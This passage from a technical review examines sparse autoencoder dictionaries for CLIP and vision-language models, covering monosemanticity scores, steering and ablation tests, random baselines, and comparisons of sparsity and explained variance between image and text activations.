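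Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with $k = 20$ on CLIP ViT-L/14, using the CLS token at four layers and the final image embedding. They used expansion factors from 1 to 64 and DINOv2 as the separate encoder. The next table gives results for the final embedding, which has 768 dimensions. The averages and explained variances come from the appendix to the paper's earlier version.

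| Expansion factor | BatchTopK: explained variance (%) | Average score | Highest score | Matryoshka: explained variance (%) | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 66.8 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 71.6 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 77.1 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 74.1 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 78.2 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 76.0 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 78.6 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 77.6 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
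| 64 | 79.1 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

L0 on test images stayed close to 20 and reached about 22 at the largest width. The average and highest scores for CLIP's own neurons, the individual entries of the embedding, were both 0.01.

The highest score is weak evidence about a typical latent. It is the maximum over 768 latents in the narrowest dictionary and 49,152 in the widest, so it would tend to rise with width even if latents were no purer on average. A score of 1.00 also requires nearly identical images, which is most likely when only two or three images activate the latent.

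### Why all raw neurons get the same score

Much of the very large gap in scores between latents and raw neurons comes from the formula. The raw neurons' scores average 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. A latent is inactive on most images, so most pairs of images have no weight in its score. A raw neuron has a positive or negative value on every image, and the rescaling moves most of these values to the middle of the range. All pairs then have similar weights, so the score is roughly the average similarity of two random images.

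A raw neuron whose strongest images were all parrots would therefore also score about 0.01. The comparison shows that latents are more selective than neurons, which the sparsity rule already guarantees. It is weak evidence that latents are closer to having one meaning. A fairer test would compute each neuron's score from only its strongest activations, using as many images as activate a typical latent.

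### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 pairs drawn from CLIP's raw neurons, two CLIP dictionaries and one SigLIP dictionary. For each pair, annotators saw two grids, each showing the 16 images that most strongly activated one of the neurons or latents, and chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three of the 71 annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided.

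The majority chose the higher-scoring set in 82.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the scores were:

| Difference in score | under 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | over 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (%) | 56 | 66 | 71 | 81 | 85 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 100 |

The overall figure weights all sizes of difference equally, but small differences are much more common. Scores within the final-embedding dictionaries have a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, so two latents picked at random from the same dictionary will usually differ by less than 0.2. In that range, people agreed with the score only 56% to 66% of the time. The score reliably separates very pure latents from very mixed ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two ordinary latents is purer.

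The score measures how similar a latent's images are, which isn't the same as whether the latent has one meaning. A latent for the colour red could respond to apples, cars and dresses, and it would get a low score because those images look varied, even though it has one meaning. In a Matryoshka dictionary trained on photographs of plants and animals, the first group of latents, which the training pushes towards broad concepts, had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the last and most specialised group. Some of the broad latents may be polysemantic, but the score can't distinguish them from latents that are merely general.

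### What the strongest images hide

The annotators saw only 16 images per latent, while the score uses every image with a non-zero activation. Suppose 16 parrots, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, activate a latent at full strength. Another 1,000 images, unrelated to the parrots and to each other, activate it at a tenth of that strength. The 120 pairs of parrots have a total weight of 120. The mixed pairs have a weight of $16 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 1{,}600$, and the pairs of unrelated images have about 4,995. The score is

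$$\frac{120 \times 0.8}{120 + 1{,}600 + 4{,}995} = 0.014$$

An annotator would call this latent a perfect parrot detector, yet it scores no better than a raw neuron. The low score is justified if the weak activations matter to the network, but neither the images nor the score can show whether they do. The choice of test matters in practice because ReLU dictionaries with a weak sparsity penalty have many weakly active latents. Showing only the images that activate each latent most strongly can make these latents seem much more specific than they are.

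### Sparser codes, wider dictionaries and better reconstruction

Sparser codes score higher. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final embedding with different values of $k$:

| $k$ | L0 | Explained variance (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 31.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 60.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 66.8 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 50.1 | 74.9 | 0.07 |

The caption of this table gives an expansion factor of 16, but the row for $k = 20$ matches the dictionary with an expansion factor of 1, so these dictionaries probably have 768 latents each.

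If so, part of the trend follows from arithmetic. With $k = 50$, the average latent is active on 6.5% of images, or about 3,250 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Each class has 50 images there, so the latent must respond to at least 65 classes. With $k = 1$, the average latent is active on about 60 images and could respond to a single class, but the dictionary then does little more than sort images into groups and loses more than two thirds of the variance.

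Prisma's developers found that their TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ remained polysemantic. That fits the low scores at $k = 50$, although Prisma's dictionaries are much wider and some cover patches. Jacquier and colleagues also got higher scores when they halved $k$.

Width has a less consistent effect. The average score rises up to an expansion factor of 4 to 8 and then falls. At 64 it is about the same as at 1 for BatchTopK, and lower for Matryoshka. A wider dictionary still has more latents above any given score because it has so many more latents overall, but a randomly chosen latent is no more likely to have one clear meaning.

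Dictionaries that reconstruct better don't reliably have latents with clearer meanings. Raising $k$ improves reconstruction but lowers the monosemanticity score. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, but most of them score higher. With an expansion factor of 4, the BatchTopK dictionaries at layers 11 and 22 both explain about 75% of the variance, but their average scores are 0.04 and 0.20.

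Artificial data allow a stricter test because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on sums of about 20 features each, drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

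### Biases of the similarity encoder

The Monosemanticity Score depends on the encoder that compares the images. When Pach and colleagues compared images with a CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the average score of CLIP's raw neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48, and that of the Matryoshka dictionary with an expansion factor of 4 rose from 0.23 to 0.62. Scores rose because CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar embeddings. Measured as a share of the distance from the raw neurons' score to a perfect score, the dictionary's result is 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, so most of the apparent improvement disappears.

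Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for the vision-language model BLIP2 and 0.07 for a DINOv3 model built on a convolutional network. Monosemanticity Scores followed the same order whichever model the dictionary came from. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same encoder.

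Crowding mainly affects the level of the scores. In the user study, scores based on CLIP agreed with the annotators about as often as those based on DINOv2. An encoder may also fail to capture the property that a latent represents, which is a harder problem. Latents in the middle layers might respond to textures or edges, and DINOv2's final embeddings of two images with the same texture may be dissimilar if the images show different objects. This could explain some of the low scores at layer 11.

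Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no second encoder. They call it the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after a psychologist's theory of similarity. They describe each image by the set $B_n$ of latents that are active on it above their average level, and measure the overlap between two images as

$$J(n,m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

A latent's score is the average overlap between images that activate it. A latent for wings scores high if it is usually active together with latents for beaks and feathers, because its images then overlap a lot. For DINOv3, the rank correlation between this score and the Monosemanticity Score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 dictionaries. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

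The new score has its own bias towards sparser dictionaries. All images in the comparison share at least the latent under test, which raises the minimum overlap more when fewer latents are active. If two images have 10 active latents each and share only that one, the overlap is $1/19 = 0.05$, but with 64 active latents each it is $1/127 = 0.008$. The TopK dictionaries with $k = 10$ scored highest, but it is unclear how much of their lead reflects purer latents.

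Dead latents can distort an average score whether they are left out or counted as zeros. Filus and Pokuciński leave out latents with a score of zero, which matters little because at most 12% of the latents in any of their dictionaries are dead. If 75% of latents were dead, an average of 0.40 over the live ones would be 0.10 over all of them. When dead latents count as zeros, the average depends partly on how many latents are live, as in the mean-centring results for DINOv3.

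### Testing latents by changing them

If a latent activates on similar images, they suggest a meaning, but they don't show that the network uses the latent that way. Stevens and colleagues argue that researchers should treat such interpretations as hypotheses and test them by changing the latent's activation.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues did this for CLIP ViT-B/32. They set one latent to a high value on all patches and compared CLIP's probabilities for a vocabulary of 5,000 words before and after. Their measure, steerability, adds up the squared changes in probability over all words $v$ and averages them over images:

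$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{v} \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

$S$ is close to 1 if a latent moves all the probability to one word that started near zero, and about $1/n$ if it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ such words. Joseph and colleagues call a latent steerable if $S$ exceeds 0.1. Of 12,000 latents from a ReLU dictionary at layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one concept.

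A latent can pass this test without having one meaning. It passes even if it divides the probability among nine words, and the words need not be related. Joseph and colleagues give the example of a latent that promotes both "carrot" and "organization". A latent with one meaning may also fail, either because the vocabulary lacks the right word or because the very high activation pushes the network into a state that no real image produces.

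In a sample of a quarter of the latents (about 12,300) and a quarter of the neurons (192), latents could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%) and raw neurons towards about 50 (1%). Per unit, the neurons reached roughly six times as many words. Similar proportions of latents and neurons are steerable, so the dictionary's advantage is that it has many more units.

Pach and colleagues changed latents in the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images in text. They compared the latents with DiffMean, an established method that steers along the difference between two average activations. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results for 100 latents:

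| Test | SAE latents (%) | DiffMean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appears | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Answer still follows the prompt | 85.8 | 66.2 |
| Both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Description of unrelated images stays correct | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| Both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

The latents caused less damage to everything else, which is good evidence that their directions are fairly specific, but they were not much better at adding or removing a concept. More than half of the attempts to add a concept failed. Some latents had no clear effect, and a latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. This imprecision may not come from the latent, because the language model may be unable to distinguish the breeds.

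In another experiment, Pach and colleagues activated the first 1,000 latents, rather than a selection of promising ones, one at a time while LLaVA described a blank white image in one word. Steering raised the average CLIP similarity between that word and the images that most strongly activated the latent from 0.212 to 0.259. The similarity is 0.185 for randomly matched images and class names and 0.283 for correctly matched ones, so the increase was almost half the gap between random and correct labels.

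Filus and Pokuciński tested the opposite change, deleting latents. They trained a linear classifier for 100 image classes on the latents, set the latents most important for a class to zero, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. Dictionaries with higher average scores lost more accuracy. With one latent deleted from CLIP dictionaries, the correlation between average score and accuracy loss was 0.78 for Filus and Pokuciński's own score and 0.72 for the Monosemanticity Score. With 32 deleted, neither correlation was statistically significant.

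The dictionaries in this test differed in $k$, which probably affects both quantities. With only 10 active latents per image, a classifier has fewer other latents to use, so deleting one harms classification more, even if the latent is polysemantic. Very sparse codes also lost information about the classes. On the widest BatchTopK dictionaries for CLIP, the classifier's accuracy was 56% with $k = 10$ and 88% with $k = 64$, compared with 90% on the original activations. The loss was much smaller for DINOv3, where accuracy was 90% with $k = 10$, 92% with $k = 64$ and 93% on the original activations.

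### Latents that respond to the whole image

A score based on whole images ignores where in the image a latent is active. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained PatchSAE on patch tokens to locate where each latent is active. They also removed latents to measure their influence on classification.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, argue that a label such as "dog" doesn't show whether a latent responds to the whole animal or only to fur. They call the image area that a latent's activity depends on its information scope. To measure it, they take two crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch. Most patches appear in both crops with the same pixels but different positions and surroundings. If a latent responds to local content, its activity should stay on the same content. The Contextual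 Dependency Score is the distance the activity moves, divided by the diagonal of the area the crops share and averaged over the five images that activate the latent most strongly.

Ro and colleagues applied this to BatchTopK dictionaries with $k = 30$ for the last layer of three CLIP models. Most latents had low scores, but 15% to 32% formed a separate group with high scores, which they interpret as global. These latents were mainly active on high-norm patches, which fits that interpretation. The images that activated them most strongly often had less in common than those for local latents, though some sets were clearly related.

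A global latent can therefore look polysemantic because viewers search the images for a shared object when the shared property is the overall scene. To test whether such latents carry useful information, Ro and colleagues subtracted either group's contribution from CLIP's patch tokens and trained linear classifiers on the rest:

| CLIP model | Original accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Global latents removed | Local latents removed |
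|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Removing the global latents never lowered accuracy, so the classifiers didn't need them. In the model for larger images, removing the local latents also raised accuracy, so what remained must contain plenty of information about the class. The remainder includes both the global latents and the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and the experiment doesn't show which of them holds that information. Dividing an image into labelled regions relied heavily on the local latents, and removing them cut ViT-B/16's score from 25.9 to 11.7.

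### Random dictionaries as a baseline

Photographs of the same kind of object have similar activations, so even a random direction may pick out images that look related. Neither Pach and colleagues nor Filus and Pokuciński report scores for random dictionaries, so it is hard to know how much of a latent's score comes from training.

Korznikov and colleagues compared Prisma's trained SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with untrained SAEs of the same design. They chose latents that were active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. For each latent, they displayed images with activations at the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles as well as the strongest images, which are usually the only ones shown. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the trained latents were not always clearly different from the untrained ones. The researchers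 judged the images by eye and calculated no scores, so their comparison is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the trained dictionaries are no better.

They took more detailed measurements on the language model Gemma 2 2B, training BatchTopK SAEs with parts of the dictionary frozen at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

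| Version | Explained variance (%) | Predicting a concept from one latent | Changing one fact but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing.

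The soft-frozen version's good results don't show that random directions are enough, because its directions can still change considerably during training. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to that starting point. The encoder also trains freely. The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they reconstruct far worse. But a frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE at predicting a concept from one latent, so accurate prediction from one latent is weak evidence that training found meaningful directions.

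Another control trains the dictionary as usual, but on a network with random weights. In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found interpretable latents in language models that had never been trained. These models had learned nothing, so the latents must reflect patterns in the input that random weights preserve. Images contain many such patterns, including colour, brightness and texture, so a dictionary trained on a random image encoder might also have latents that each activate on a coherent set of images.

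## Direct comparisons of images with text

In their paper on steering CLIP, Joseph and colleagues wrote that CLIP's patch tokens have 3 to 14 times as many active latents as GPT-2's tokens, which they took as a sign of fundamental differences in how the two models process information. But they report ranges of 300 to 700 latents for CLIP and 20 to 50 for GPT-2, which give ratios between 6 and 35, so the multiple of 3 can't come from these figures. The Prisma paper's figures, more than 500 against 12 to 74, give a ratio of at least about 7.

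In early layers, the CLS token has about as many active latents as a GPT-2 token, but at that point it contains little information about the image.

### What differs between the two sides

CLIP ViT-B/32 and GPT-2 Small are similar in size, with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream each. They differ more in training. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and each of its patches can attend to the whole image. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

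The dictionaries are harder to compare. The CLIP dictionaries have 49,152 latents, and most were trained with L1 penalties too weak to make them sparse. Joseph and colleagues describe the explained variance of these dictionaries as comparable to that of language dictionaries, but the Prisma paper gives no explained variance, width or penalty for GPT-2. Using the same L1 coefficient for both networks wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations. The comparison also depends on which GPT-2 dictionary is used, since the highest L0 in the GPT-2 range is six times the lowest.

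Language dictionaries can have more than 74 active latents. Joseph and colleagues cite work in which TopK dictionaries for language models performed best with $k$ between 32 and 256. An image dictionary with 500 active latents per patch has about twice as many as a language dictionary at $k = 256$.

### The same number of active latents

TopK dictionaries allow a fairer comparison, because the researcher fixes L0 and can compare explained variance. The table combines results for CLIP and the language models Pythia 70M, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures come from the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their dictionaries.

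| Source | Activations | Dimensions | L0 | Explained variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | CLIP ViT-L/14, all tokens, eight layers | 1,024 | 32 | 64 to 76 |
| Ro and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14, patches, last layer | 1,024 | about 30 | 82 |
| Ro and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, patches, last layer | 768 | about 30 | 90 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Pythia 70M, text | 512 | about 32 | 76 |
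| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, text, 131,000 latents | not public | 32 | 58 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, text, a million latents | not public | 32 | 64 |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, all tokens, layers 1 to 11 | 768 | 64 | 68 to 83 |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, CLS token, all layers | 768 | 64 | 84 to 96 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, text | 4,096 | about 64 | 58 |

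With about 32 active latents, the CLIP dictionaries explain 64% to 90% of the variance and the language dictionaries 58% to 76%. With 64, even the worst layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 has more of its variance explained than Llama. Ro and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same kind on a total of twelve image encoders, explaining between 78% and 97% of the variance. These results do not suggest that images need more active latents than text at these sparsity levels.

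The comparison is rough. About 80% of the latents in the Llama dictionary were dead, so a better-trained dictionary would probably explain more. GPT-4 and Llama are also much larger than CLIP's image encoder, and a longer activation vector can hold more content.

High explained variance may also be easier to achieve on images. Suppose 90% of the variance of a 768-dimensional activation lies along ten directions. Twenty latents, two per direction to cover both signs, can then explain 90% of the variance with at most ten active. If the variance were spread evenly over all 768 directions, the same twenty latents would explain 1.3%. Simon and colleagues' measurements suggest that variance is more concentrated in image activations, with an effective rank of at most about 5% of the width in selected DINO layers and 46% in a layer of GPT-2. They did not test CLIP, but the difference is large enough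 that 80% explained variance might capture much less of the detail in an image token than in a text token.

### Counting per token or per input

Joseph and colleagues suggest that part of the gap between images and text comes from the number of tokens. An image with 500 active latents on each of its 50 tokens has 25,000 activations in total. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at a time, and 12 to 74 active latents on each gives a total of about 12,300 to 75,800. The image's total falls within this range. They also spread the image's total over 1,024 tokens, which gives about 25 active latents per token.

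L0 per token measures how many directions someone has to read to understand one activation vector. It also determines how much latents can interfere with each other, because interference happens within a vector. If 500 latents are active in a 768-dimensional vector, they can interfere even when the image has only 49 other tokens. The total per input matters for tasks such as circuit tracing, where a researcher has to follow activity across the whole image or text.

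A comparison of totals also needs a reason for treating one image as equivalent to 1,024 tokens. That number is GPT-2's maximum context length, which is unrelated to how much text it takes to describe an image. A 20-token caption would have 240 to 1,480 activations, so the image would have at least 17 times as many.

One could instead divide the number of active latents by the amount of raw input. A patch in ViT-B/32 contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and an English token averages about four characters. This gives roughly one active latent for every six colour values in images, and 3 to 18 per character in text. By this measure images are far sparser than text, although a colour value carries much less information than a character because neighbouring values are so similar.

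Both totals include repeat activations of the same latent. For example, a latent for sky that is active on twenty patches adds twenty to the figure of 25,000. In the CLIP transcoders from the icon study, up to 51,200 activations per image involved only about 2,460 different latents per layer. A researcher listing the concepts in an image would care most about the number of different latents, and comparing images with text on this measure would require the same count for text.

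### Smaller patches

If an image needed a fixed total number of active latents, each smaller patch would need fewer. A ViT-B/16 patch has a quarter of the area of a ViT-B/32 patch, so 500 latents per patch should fall to about 125 at the same explained variance.

The closest evidence comes from the CLTs that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained for both networks. Each cell gives the average explained variance, in percent, for ViT-B/32 and then for ViT-B/16:

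| Dataset | TopK | Abs-TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.0, 93.7 | 88.9, 92.0 | 88.9, 93.7 |
| COCO | 91.2, 93.8 | 89.3, 89.5 | 89.7, 95.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 90.0, 94.5 | 85.0, 90.8 | 89.8, 95.1 |

ViT-B/16 scores higher in all nine comparisons. On ImageNet-100, its TopK dictionary leaves about 45% less variance unexplained, although both dictionaries have 128 active latents per token. The advantage is less clear for Abs-TopK on COCO, where explained variance hardly changes and cosine similarity falls slightly, from 0.944 to 0.934. The JumpReLU results are weaker evidence because their L0 is unknown.

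These results fit the patch-size explanation, but the two networks were also trained separately. ViT-B/16 produces about four times as many tokens from the same images, so its CLTs saw about four times as many activations over the same ten epochs.

Ro and colleagues avoid that second problem by sampling four patches from each ImageNet image for every encoder. Their encoders include CLIP ViT-L/14 and the version of it for images 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Patches are 14 pixels wide in both, but the larger image has 576 of them instead of 256, so each shows less than half as much of the scene. At about 30 active latents, explained variance rises from 82% with the smaller images to 88% with the larger ones.

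The pattern doesn't hold across networks of different sizes. ViT-B/16 has only 196 patches, each covering more of the scene than a patch in either version of ViT-L/14, yet its dictionary explains the most variance, 90%. ViT-B/16 is smaller and has shorter activation vectors, which may affect explained variance more than the area each patch covers. Patches with unusually large activations could also affect all three scores.

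None of this shows that the total per image is constant. One could test that by training a CLT with $k = 32$ on ViT-B/16 and comparing it with the existing $k = 128$ CLT for ViT-B/32. If smaller patches simply divide the same content, the two CLTs should explain about the same share of variance.

### Images and text in one network

Vision-language models pass images and text through the same layers. In the common LLaVA design, an image encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the text tokens. Both kinds of token have the same number of dimensions, so one dictionary can be trained on both. However, this dictionary describes how a language model represents images, which may differ from how CLIP represents them.

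In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a mixture of image and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT, a model of this design with seven billion parameters. They used 1.2 million captioned images and trained one dictionary at each of five layers, with about 32,000 latents and an average L0 of 5. They stress the need to balance the two kinds of token. They give L0 only for all tokens together, but if half the tokens were from images, the image tokens could average at most 10 active latents, even if the text tokens had none. This is far below the hundreds in Prisma's dictionaries. They measure fidelity by loss recovered, so the explained variance at this sparsity is unknown.

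Rajaram and colleagues replaced the model's tokens with dictionary reconstructions and measured its accuracy on questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced only the image tokens, but dropped to near chance when they replaced all tokens. They think the text reconstructions failed because they trained the dictionaries mainly on captions and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The difference may therefore not mean that the dictionaries work better on images.

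Another of their experiments shows that the image test was easy to pass at later layers. When they set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed about as coherent as before, because the relevant information had already moved into the text tokens. Three of the five dictionaries are at layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a poor reconstruction of the image tokens should do little harm.

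They also found directions for image classes that change what the model describes, and about 20 latents could reproduce most of the effect of such a direction. This suggests that broad information about an image's subject can be fairly sparse in the language model, even if the whole activation isn't.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports on TopK transcoders with $k = 48$ for Gemma 3 4B, which represents each image with 256 tokens. It found that in every layer, transcoders trained on images and text left less variance unexplained than those trained on text alone, with the largest difference in the middle layers. This doesn't show that image tokens are easier to reconstruct. The researchers evaluated each transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the two scores have different denominators. A transcoder can also improve its score on mixed data just by distinguishing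 images from text, as with pooled CLS and patch tokens.

The share of dead latents was much higher in early layers, such as layer 3, than around layer 15. The researchers suspect that early layers contain densely packed image information that would need a wider dictionary. A shared offset is another possible cause. They also often saw near-duplicate visual latents active together. If several latents represent the same visual property, a high L0 on an image token overstates how many different properties the token contains.

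*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compared SAEs trained on the text tokens, the image tokens or the full sequence of one vision-language model. The text-only SAE had the lowest unexplained variance. But all three started from a dictionary already trained on the underlying language model, which gives text an advantage. The directions of the image-only and full-sequence SAEs changed more, especially in early layers. The study includes a control with random starting directions, but only for the full sequence. An image-only SAE trained from scratch would show how much of the difference comes from the starting point.

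### Using a text dictionary on images

The training data can change L0 by far more than the gap that Joseph and colleagues reported. *SAE-V* (2025) compared SAEs trained on text with SAEs trained on images and text together. For Chameleon-7B, the text-trained dictionary averaged 24,758 active latents on multimodal input and the jointly trained one averaged 50. *SAE-V* attributes this difference to the text dictionary never having seen image tokens. For LLaVA-NeXT, the jointly trained dictionary was denser than the text-trained one. But joint training improved reconstruction in every model tested. A high L0 can therefore mean that the dictionary doesn't suit the data, rather than that the data are complex.

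Researchers have also used this mismatch to locate where image tokens begin to resemble text inside a language model. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposed passing image tokens through SAEs trained on text and measuring reconstruction error and sparsity at each layer. If both approach their values for text at a given layer, the text latents can probably represent the image tokens at that layer.

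Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated this test with two sizes of Gemma 2 and with Llama 3.1 8B. In the Gemma models, image tokens had dense codes and high reconstruction errors in early layers, and their density and errors approached those of text only near the final layers. In Llama, image tokens had dense codes and high errors throughout. The paper presents these results as curves, without L0 values.

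They then trained the projector to produce tokens that the text dictionaries could reconstruct, leaving the image encoder, the language model and the dictionaries unchanged. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the answer or caption, $e^l$ is an image token's activation at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers with the extra constraint, here the first five. With this loss, image tokens matched text tokens in error and sparsity from the first layer onwards in all three language models.

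The constraint's effect on performance varied. With DINOv2 as the image encoder, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, fell from 43.5% to 42.1% for the smaller Gemma model but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama. The tokens therefore still contained enough information for the task. Kravets and colleagues also edited the tokens in the smaller Gemma model, using text latents to replace one object with another. The description changed correctly, with no invented details, for 59 of 100 images, compared with 3 without the constraint.

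This is good evidence that the dense codes came largely from the projector, since the image encoder was the same in both cases. It doesn't show that everything in DINOv2's activations has a sparse code. The projector can weaken whatever the text latents can't represent, such as an exact texture, and this loss would barely affect answers to questions about objects. The error in the formula also depends on the norm of the activations, so part of the improvement could come from giving image tokens about the same norm as text tokens.

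Counts per patch also call for caution because the latents active on a CLIP patch token can represent things elsewhere in the image. In the same study, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most strongly activated a latent for an object lay inside that object's bounding box. With the smaller Gemma model, it did in 93% of cases for DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP.

### How much of the gap remains

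With around 32 or 64 active latents, the gap between CLIP and language models disappears, and CLIP is often ahead in the published figures. The multiple of 3 to 14 mostly reflects ReLU dictionaries trained with little pressure to be sparse. A real difference may remain at higher fidelity. ReLU dictionaries for most of CLIP's early MLPs needed many hundreds of active latents at that level, but there are no matching figures for GPT-2.

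No published study appears to have trained the same dictionaries on CLIP ViT-B/32 and GPT-2 Small and compared explained variance over a range of L0. The two networks suit this comparison because they have the same depth and width. Both sets of dictionaries would need the same activation rule, number of latents, number of training tokens and centring. Repeating the comparison with whitened activations would show whether image activations seem easier to reconstruct only because their variance lies along a few directions. Simon and colleagues trained one dictionary design on both image and language models, but they used it to compare death rates.

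The equivalent experiment in a vision-language model would require training separate dictionaries on image tokens and text tokens at the same layer, both starting from random directions. It would also require reporting L0, explained variance and dead latents for each token type, because averages over both can hide a large difference.

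## Theories of why images might need more active latents

If image encoders need more active latents than language models at high fidelity, the reason could be that visual concepts vary continuously, that a patch contains more information than a text token, or that training gives an encoder no reason to be sparse. Sparse sums of independent directions may also be a poor model of both kinds of network.

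### Continuous concepts

A latent can grow stronger or weaker, but it always points in the same direction. That suits a concept that is either present or absent. Pose, colour, curvature and position vary smoothly, and as they do, the transformer's activation may move along a curve or curved surface (a manifold). A dictionary can span the manifold with a few latents that act together as coordinates, which raises L0. It can also tile the manifold with many latents that each cover a small part, which uses up more of the dictionary.

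Take an angle $\theta$ that the network stores as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle, and a dictionary with $N$ evenly spaced directions. If only the nearest latent is active, the average share of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2}$$

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. With two neighbouring latents active, the error is zero for any $N$ of three or more.

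Real manifolds can bend through more dimensions than a plain circle does. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied how InceptionV1, an older convolutional image classifier, represents the orientation of a curved line. As the line turns through 360°, its representation traces loops that wind once, twice and three times, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance respectively. The table compares the plain circle with a manifold made of only these three loops. Spanning uses a positive and a negative latent for each dimension.

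| Manifold | Method | Latents | Active | Variance unexplained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Tiling | 4 | 1 | 18.2 |
| Circle | Tiling | 8 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Circle | Tiling | 32 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Circle | Spanning | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three loops | Tiling | 8 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Three loops | Tiling | 32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Three loops | Spanning the largest loop | 4 | 2 | 33.7 |
| Three loops | Spanning the two largest | 8 | 4 | 13.5 |
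| Three loops | Spanning all three | 12 | 6 | 0 |

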